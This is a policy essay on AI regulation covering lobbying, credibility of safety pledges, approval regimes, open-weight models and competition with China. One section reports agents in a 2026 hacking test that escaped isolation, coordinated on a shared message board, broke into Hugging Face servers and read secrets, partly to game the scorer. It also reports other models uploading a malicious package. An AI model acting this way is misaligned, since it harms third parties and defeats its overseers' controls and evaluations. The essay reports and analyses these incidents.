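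The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running. Groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million on the race, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Leading the Future attacked Bores, and he lost to Micah Lasher.

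That same June, OpenAI praised the RAISE Act in its plan as part of the foundation for federal law, while a group funded by its president, Greg Brockman, was attacking the Act's sponsor. Brockman's donations are his own, and OpenAI can fairly say that it doesn't run the group. Both the company and the group also want federal law to replace state law. Still, a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill would probably pay more attention to the attacks than to the plan.

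Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million is an exception, though it is less than a quarter of the total. Critics see a commercial motive for Anthropic's spending. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told the Post. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that large companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them. Anthropic denies that it wants to ban open-weight models, which compete with its own. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, Amodei argues that such models may be riskier because nobody can withdraw them, but he wants safety tests instead of a ban.

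### Opposing and narrowing laws

A company's response to a particular bill is better evidence of its views than its general support for regulation, and OpenAI is the clearest example. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper objecting to wording in the draft AI Act that could have put general-purpose models such as GPT-3 in the strict "high-risk" category. In May 2023 Altman called for licensing in Senate testimony. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, a threat he withdrew after two days. Time magazine published the 2022 paper that June. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's aims. The final Act gave general-purpose models separate rules, as Google and Microsoft had also wanted.

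California's bill SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence, but OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set rules on national security and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it only required companies to do the testing they had already promised. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta was especially worried about liability for open models that other people had altered. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it.

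In early 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Amodei publicly opposed and the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Trump has kept asking for a law that would replace state rules. In June 2026 Anthropic said Congress should pass a "rigorous" federal law before blocking state ones, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

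The five companies' positions on three sets of rules look like this:

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Wanted firms following EU or federal arrangements to count as compliant |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Signed | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed, with reservations | Didn't endorse; a trade group it funds criticised the law |
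| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Called it a positive step after it passed |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety chapter | No known position |

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of binding rules, and its election spending matches its public statements. Google usually says it wants regulation, then argues for a lighter or more distant version of the bill, often through a trade group. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry and supported SB 1047, but he has not supported regulation consistently. In December 2025 his company xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data.

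OpenAI has the widest gap between its general statements and its positions on particular bills. It supported licences when no bill requiring them was close to passing, but opposed a weaker bill that was close to passing. OpenAI says it wants one national system instead of fifty state ones. This fits its later letters reasonably well, but doesn't explain why Altman called federal approval disastrous in 2025.

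Anthropic's spending has matched its words more closely, but it also softened a bill before supporting it. In July 2024 it asked California to remove from SB 1047 most of the state's power to act before harm occurred, along with a proposed state agency to oversee developers. The legislature made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Less than two years later, Anthropic asked Congress to let an agency stop models before they did harm. Models had become much more dangerous by then, which is a good reason to change position, but Anthropic had helped weaken a bill containing some of the power it later decided the government needed.

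## What makes a developer credible, and have developers kept their promises?

An official can't learn much from a developer's promise to be careful, because a careless developer would promise the same thing. Testimony, pledges and published policies are informative only if a careless company would lose too much by copying them.

### Signals that a careless company won't copy

Suppose two developers each want an approval worth 100 to them. One is careful and the other is careless, but the regulator can't tell which is which. Signing a pledge with no penalty for breaking it costs each developer 5, mostly in staff time. If the regulator believes companies that sign, each developer gains a net 95 by signing. Both therefore sign, and the regulator still can't tell which one is careful.

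Open testing by a third party costs the careful developer 10. It costs the careless one 150, because the testers keep finding faults, which delay the launch and put off customers. The careful developer still comes out 90 ahead, but the careless one would lose 50 and refuses. The regulator can now treat a volunteer as careful. In general, a signal separates the two when

cost to a careful developer < value of approval < cost to a careless one

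The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973, using job applicants who get a degree to show employers that they are able.

The test separates careful developers from careless ones only while it costs the careless developer more than approval is worth. If approval becomes worth 200 and the test still costs 150, the careless developer gains 50 by taking it. Approval of the first AGI-level systems could be worth far more than approval of today's models, so a test that once deterred careless developers may stop doing so. The test also stops working if the careless developer can reduce its cost to, say, 60 by choosing the testers, narrowing their questions and cutting embarrassing passages.

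A pledge can become informative if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. With a 30% chance of getting caught, the careless developer will sign and cheat unless the penalty is above about 317, since 5 + 0.3 × 317 is roughly 100. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to be above 950. The wording of a promise therefore matters, because nobody can catch a violation if the promise is too vague to establish what counts as one.

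CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, from October 2023, applied similar ideas to AI. It defined costly signals as statements or actions that cause the sender to lose something if it backs down, and described four ways to send them. A company can bind itself with a public commitment, spend money it can't recover on testing facilities, accept continuing costs such as regular verification, or pay up front for something that may later earn the money back, such as a model that is easier to interpret.

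The report's case studies covered military AI, governments' promises to use AI democratically, and the release of language models. In the language model study, CSET credited Anthropic with a costly signal for holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, because the delay lost Anthropic early customers that it could not easily win back. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company delayed a release out of caution or because its product wasn't ready, and CSET itself warns that officials may misread signals when they lack context. Companies clearly care about such judgements. Altman complained to Helen Toner, a co-author of the report who was on OpenAI's board, that the report criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic.

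### Persuading a regulator without lying

A developer can also mislead a regulator by choosing when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research to persuade an evaluator to approve its product. As in *Regulation with Experimentation*, the results are public and the firm profits equally from good and bad products. As evidence arrives, the firm decides whether to continue the research, apply for approval or give up.

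If a developer can make one take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 systems were unsafe, a safe system brought a benefit of 10, and an unsafe one did 1,000 of harm. The regulator should approve a system once its chance of being unsafe is just under 1%. If testing is free and instant, developers can get all 980 safe systems approved, along with about 10 of the 20 unsafe ones. The benefit is then 9,800 and the harm is about the same, so the public is no better off than under a ban, even though every published result was true.

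The evaluator can do better by demanding more evidence. But if it has no fixed standard and can always ask for more, the firm gives up sooner on products with poor early results, including some good ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that the evaluator should commit in advance to a standard somewhat easier than the one it would otherwise apply. The firm then does more research, and both sides are better off. When research is free and instant, an evaluator that commits gets every decision right.

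The American review of 2026 looks more like the open-ended version, since officials can ask for changes and have published no standard. Under the model, they have a reason to publish one even if they don't care about developers' convenience. But when research is expensive or delay is harmful, society may do better by leaving more control with the firm. The result also depends on the firm being unable to hide unfavorable findings, which a frontier developer often can.

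### How companies scored on their pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first detailed check of the 2023 White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the team then settled the rest.

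Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting the weights of unreleased models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero for security, while companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the questions on watermarking. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, signing early gave some indication of a company's practices, but the pledge may not have changed what any company did.

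Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul pledge, whose most basic requirement was to publish a safety framework. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the other twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding comparison for a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

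The Seoul signatories had promised to define the risk they would consider intolerable, but every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to hold a company to them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning such commitments into specific controls before a reviewer judges compliance.

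A third assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), tries to cover conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, and its experts include several prominent critics of the industry. Its scores run from 0 to 4.3, the equivalent of an A+:

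| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 1.17 | 0.65 |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, but its score fell by only 0.03, so the lower grade means very little. xAI's fall to an F is a real change. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. The assessments use different methods but still rank the same three companies ahead of Meta and xAI. That is some reason to trust the order, though the assessments give much less reason to think the leaders are safe enough.

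### Promises that changed

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Counting the frameworks' 173 new commitments as changes too lowers that share to just under half.

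Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision. The accounts gave no hint of 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies left 70% of weakenings unclear, compared with 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of its revisions.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The company removed the number and the dates in the new version, while saying in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

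Claude models did much of the coding for the study, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Checks with other Claude models changed the figures by a few points but not the overall pattern. Zhu doesn't claim that companies meant to hide anything, since people who write a list of changes may describe only the parts they worked on.

The most important change is to developers' pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and The Next Web reports that its new policy commits it only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are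 blazing ahead".

His argument has some force, because a pause by one careful company could leave the field to less careful ones. Making the condition explicit is also more honest than leaving in place a promise the company no longer expects to honour. But regulators should note that the companies changed the original pledge before it required much of them. It looked credible in 2023 because it seemed to commit them to a sacrifice, but no model was near the danger levels at the time.

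Developers have also published some safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI published its final safety framework about three months after its own deadline of May 2025. It launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. Promises of resources are even harder to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. People familiar with the team doing this research told reporters that it never got close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

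### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, though many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages.

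The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on duty let the test continue |
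| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory, which wipes the message board; the agents create a new one |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI finds agents in its own systems and connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had tied for the best security score in the study of the White House pledges, so a good record of disclosure did not guarantee good containment.

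OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined mainly because they thought it would help the group learn to cheat.

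This corrected OpenAI's first account, given on 21 July, which said that the models broke in to obtain test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mostly to learn how the test was scored. Many had already worked out their flags by a forbidden route and feared that the scorer would disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the route, so the attack didn't raise their scores. OpenAI had called its first findings preliminary, and there is no sign that it meant to mislead anyone, but without outside investigators the first account would probably have gone uncorrected for longer.

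However, the investigation was restricted. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its repairs would work. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators took no payment and said they had noted in the text every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the model that had led the attack. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

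OpenAI did accept some of the burden that makes a signal informative. It invited the investigators back twice, extending two days on site to six, and gave them more than a thousand full transcripts. But a developer that can exclude its own safeguards from an investigation avoids much of the scrutiny a careless company would fear. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms for audits, partly so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. METR has separately called for investigations that trace the causes of such behaviour and judge the planned repairs, which The Decoder says could take weeks or months.

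Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September. According to the company's own assessment in September, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal anything.

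### Did disclosure make anyone trust them more?

OpenAI had little choice about its first admission, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was tracing it. OpenAI's 26 August report is better evidence of candour, because outsiders might never have learned about the missed warnings in May and June otherwise. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, so its disclosure was probably more voluntary, although OpenAI's case had made such a search hard to avoid.

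OpenAI's candour also created legal risk. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week the report came out, and other states asked it to preserve documents. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The report conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". California can use that admission to argue that OpenAI had been warned. OpenAI can reply that the warnings are clearer in hindsight, and that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, given that one of its teams had already seen warning signs.

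A lawsuit like this gives developers a reason to be careful, but also to write less down. American aviation law partly addresses this by barring the accident investigation board's reports from lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would protect candour but could make it harder for victims to prove their case.

The federal government reacted very differently from the states. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its report, and according to Brockman, officials requested no changes. They may have trusted OpenAI more because of its openness, or because it had delayed Astra and strengthened its safeguards. Or they may have given the incident little weight. Nobody has published evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

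Regulators could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the number of incidents a company reports. Suppose a careful developer has two incidents and finds both, while a careless one has ten and finds only one. The careless developer then has the better public record. Regulators need to know how hard each company looked, so Anthropic's count of the transcripts it searched is almost as useful as its count of incidents.

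### A safe reputation or a friendly one?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that two audiences can interpret the same signal differently. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons even when officials threatened to punish it, and it became the first American company that the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk", according to The Next Web. For people worried about reckless AI companies, the refusal was strong evidence of sincerity, because a developer that didn't care about its limits would have dropped them. The Pentagon saw it as evidence that a supplier might refuse an order. Anthropic kept this promise despite the punishment, but it had loosened its pledge on pausing only days before the designation.

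Anthropic's rivals fared better. At almost the same time, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, and xAI had accepted a similar standard. The difference may have been partly substantive, since Anthropic wanted limits that didn't depend on what the law allowed. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

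| Developer | Safety index, July 2026 | Federal treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Pentagon blacklisting; 18-day suspension of Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Pentagon agreement; 12-day delay to GPT-5.6; no reported changes to Astra |
| xAI | 0.65 | Pentagon agreement; no known delay to a model |

This table suggests that a reputation for safety is not what matters most to federal officials. Political standing is a plausible explanation for the pattern. Bove notes that Amodei has resisted the administration's demands more than other prominent technology executives. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which is a broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

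But the table can't prove it. Anthropic's models also had the cyber abilities that worried officials most, and the government delayed GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. Officials may have ignored xAI because its models seemed less dangerous. And the Pentagon was choosing a supplier, not judging whether the public could safely use a model. The courts haven't settled the government's motive either, because they have reached conflicting decisions on the Pentagon's two designations.

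Three developers are too few to separate the effects of safety, capability and politics, especially when officials keep their reasons secret. Anthropic's record may even have shortened the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted 18 days. A better test would compare two equally capable models from developers with different safety records, under a published standard and with written reasons for each decision. Until then, developers can't tell whether a dollar would do more to win approval if spent on safety or on lobbying.

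## Whom does an approval rule favour, and what does it miss?

A large developer can afford both safety work and lobbying, while a small one may struggle to pay for either. Approval can widen this gap if a review costs every applicant about the same. Suppose it costs $5 million in staff time, testing and legal advice. That adds 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run but 25% to the cost of a $20 million one. Waiting may hurt a small company even more. If a review takes a month, a start-up with one model and enough cash for a year spends a twelfth of its remaining time waiting.

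*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warned that licensing could hold back useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. The brief preferred incident reports and outside audits under government supervision, which would inform officials without requiring a large new agency. It summarises a longer article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024). The co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former judge whom Anthropic later hired.

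The best reply to the complaint about fixed costs is to exempt small developers. A rule that covers only training runs of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would probably not apply to a $20 million run. Belfield argues that above such a threshold, complying costs a small fraction of what development costs. This answers the complaint fairly well, except for a challenger that has just reached the frontier and has little money left.

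### Who saw the rulebook

A threshold doesn't help when only some companies know the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the unpublished American framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, but smaller and open-source companies were generally left out, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

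Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials did not let the companies that saw the framework's final text in August scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A company that has discussed the draft with officials can guess its meaning much better than one that hasn't.

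The framework leaves out open-weight models, and people disagree about whom this helps. Nolan reports that some think it helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will choose closed models that look "government-approved". Both effects are plausible, since some customers, such as banks, may want a model that officials have examined, while others, such as hobbyists, probably won't care.

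Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Public Citizen, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure of the review made public.

### What capture would look like

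People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often mean that incumbents want strict rules to keep out competitors. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more broadly, as industry influence resulting in a policy that harms the public interest. Influence alone isn't capture, because a company may persuade officials to adopt a good rule.

In 17 interviews held in early 2024, most of the policy experts worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or no rules. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Examples included the industry's efforts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy, though they were speaking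 two years before the framework existed.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, contrary to the usual story. OpenAI's record fits this, since Altman turned against compulsory approval as it became more likely. A captured approval agency would therefore probably be more likely to pass a large company's dangerous model than to refuse a small company's safe one.

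Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed about the industry's influence. They searched news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are good evidence that companies tried to influence officials, but weaker evidence that those attempts changed policy.

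*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, its resources are concentrated in a few companies and those companies know far more than officials do. Officials then ask the companies for advice. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding research independently of the industry and giving civil society more access to policymakers. A regulator with its own testers can still consult OpenAI without relying on the company's interpretation of test results.

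### Rewarding friends and shaping answers

Officials can also abuse an approval power. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. An official could also demand changes to how a model answers political questions. In July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only models meeting its standard of ideological neutrality. An official who controlled public releases could apply the same standard to models released to the public.

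The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September 2026 to obtain the framework and its legal basis. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and which customers get them. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One record is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance to use a model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6.

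The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which is a reasonable commercial objection to naming them. The index shows no sign of favouritism, but nobody outside the process could detect it if it existed.

Supporters of a formal approval law can reply that it would make such abuse harder. If the criteria were public and limited to severe harms, such as help with a major cyberattack, an official could not lawfully refuse a model because they disliked its politics. Written reasons would let people compare how officials treated two companies, and a judge could read classified evidence in private. Officials could publish the list of early customers once the model was on general sale, when there would be much less need for secrecy.

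Deadlines are harder to design, because the law has to say what happens if officials miss one. An overworked agency will let dangerous models through if the default is approval, but if the default is refusal, an official can block a product by ignoring it. The law could allow a limited launch of a hosted model after the deadline but require explicit approval before a developer releases the weights.

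Judicial review can also be slow, as Anthropic's long wait for a ruling on its Pentagon blacklisting showed. A ruling may deter officials from repeated abuse but come too late for the launch that led to the lawsuit.

An AGI-level system would also give its developer new opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that lawyers, teachers, health companies and the media could all press a central regulator to protect their interests. They could present fear for their jobs as concern about safety, and some might be right to worry about both. Limiting the grounds for refusal would help here too, but society would then have to deal with mass unemployment in some other way.

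Even with these protections, a determined president could abuse an approval law. But Congress can't avoid that danger by declining to pass one, since Lutnick stopped Fable 5 under an export law that gave Anthropic almost none of them.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these safeguards take effect only when a developer asks to release something. A company can keep its best model in-house and use it for AI research. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

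If AI speeds up AI research, a model awaiting approval could fall further behind its developer's latest work. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate, a company waiting three months for government approval would make progress that would once have taken six months. Across METR's plausible range, the equivalent would be about four to nine months.

A strict approval rule for public releases could even make the problem worse by giving companies a reason to release less. They can't cut releases very far, because they need customers to help pay for their chips. But a company that expected its internal models to give it a large research advantage might accept some lost sales.

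A regulator could require approval earlier, before training or internal use, but approving every internal version would be impractical because a laboratory may try many that it never sells. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) advised the White House to choose developers for review instead of individual models, arguing that a system's abilities come from the combination of a model, the software around it and the available computing power. A regulator could follow that advice by approving a laboratory's procedures and requiring separate permission for the riskiest steps, such as letting a model change its own training code.

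Mehta proposes a more gradual approach, in which companies would report dangerous abilities, signs of losing control and security failures to a government coordinator. As a system's measured risk rose, its developer would have to isolate it from networks, restrict its tools, pay for more independent audits or slow its deployment. A test result above an agreed danger level would tighten the controls immediately. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot, because neither CAISI nor the export control bureau can compel such reports. A voluntary scheme would miss the companies with the most to hide, but it could establish what a useful report contains before Congress makes reporting compulsory.

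### How much protection does a delay buy?

Open-weight models limit what a regulator can achieve by withholding approval from a closed model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

Suppose a regulator delays a closed model with a dangerous new ability by d months, and open developers would normally match that ability L months after its release. If they work independently, delaying the closed model doesn't slow them down. The delay then keeps the ability from the public for d months or L months, whichever is shorter. But open developers may also learn from closed models, for instance by training on their answers. If a share f of the delay passes on to them, then

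months of protection = the smaller of d and L + f × d

With L at three months, the results are:

| Delay to the closed model | Open developers work independently (f = 0) | Half the delay passes on (f = 0.5) | All of it passes on (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |

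Open weights therefore do little to undermine a 30-day review, but they could make a long refusal nearly pointless. If f is zero, even a permanent refusal delays attackers by only three months. After that, they can download a similar open model and strip out its safeguards, while defenders still can't use the closed one.

The right value of L depends on the danger. Raschka's figure comes from general benchmark scores, but the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), found a longer gap in cyber abilities, which most worry American officials. If L is six and a half months, a six-month delay would give full protection even if f were zero. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of f.

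The months of delay help most against cyberattacks, because defenders can use them to fix their software. Delaying a model that could help someone make a pathogen achieves much less, unless governments use the time to require DNA sellers to screen their orders.

Extending approval to open weights would protect very little at present, although an American law could at least cover the models that American companies make. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier, and so about three months behind Kimi. Refusing to let Amazon publish Ergo would mostly deny people a model weaker than one they could already download.

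The answer would be different if an American laboratory wanted to release a frontier model's weights, because no equivalent would be available for some months and nobody could recall the model. A sensible rule would require approval only for open-weight models whose dangerous abilities exceed those of models already in circulation.

### The race with China

Fear of falling behind China has already weakened the American plan. The White House withdrew the draft order with a 90-day review because it was worried about competing with China, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites the Council on Foreign Relations. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the administration as trying to contain security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race.

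The objection is much stronger against a 90-day wait than against the 30-day wait in the signed order. A 90-day wait could use up a three-month lead in public products, so customers might get a Chinese open-weight model at about the same time as its American closed equivalent. A 30-day wait would use up a third of that lead. In either case the developer loses sales but can keep using the model in its own research, unless the review restricts that too. Chinese companies also face a government wait, though apparently only for hosted chatbots.

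Requiring approval before training or internal use is a bigger disadvantage in a race, because it stops the research itself. A month of waiting could shorten a technical lead by a month. A government worried about China is therefore least likely to unilaterally accept the requirements that would do most to address internal deployment.

Steven Koonin concludes in a paper for the Hoover Institution that no country can decide alone which AI abilities exist, because frontier research is global, scientists publish much of it and anyone can buy computing power. He thinks governments can regulate the use of AI much more easily than its development. His argument holds for Kimi, which the United States cannot withdraw by refusing approval, but it is less convincing for the largest training runs. Belfield estimates that a frontier run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of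 a million people. A government could hardly overlook such a site, and very few companies make the chips to fill it.

Chip controls could therefore restrain the leaders, but they work less well on followers, because a developer three months behind can copy methods that others discovered and may need a smaller training run. Even just slowing the followers down would still be useful. In the calculation above, increasing L from three months to six doubles the protection that a permanent refusal provides when f is zero.

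### Approval across borders

If several governments required approval, a developer would lose less by waiting, since its competitors would have to wait too. Mehta would model this on Basel III, the international banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. A committee sets the standards and each country's supervisor applies them, so no global regulator is needed. CAISI, UK AISI and the European AI Office could similarly use one reporting format and recognise one another's work. China belongs to the Basel Committee, which is some evidence that rivals can share technical rules.

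Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating the same tests in every market. But if every member must accept the others' approvals, developers will apply to the most lenient one, so the members need a common minimum standard. They also need to see how the others reached their decisions. European officials can't sensibly recognise an American review with secret criteria, especially when an American spy agency decides which models the review covers. Agreeing on a common standard could also take a long time, as it has in banking. Regulators agreed on the first version of the Basel III banking rules in 2010, and American officials were still arguing about the final part in 2024.

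Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would go further. Countries would have to meet its safeguards to import the best chips. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and check that countries use it safely. It would begin with joint tests by national institutes, agree on safeguards at international summits, then monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. The condition on chips gives smaller countries a strong reason to join, but it also gives China a reason to make its own chips. The network of institutes that Belfield would build on has no Chinese member.

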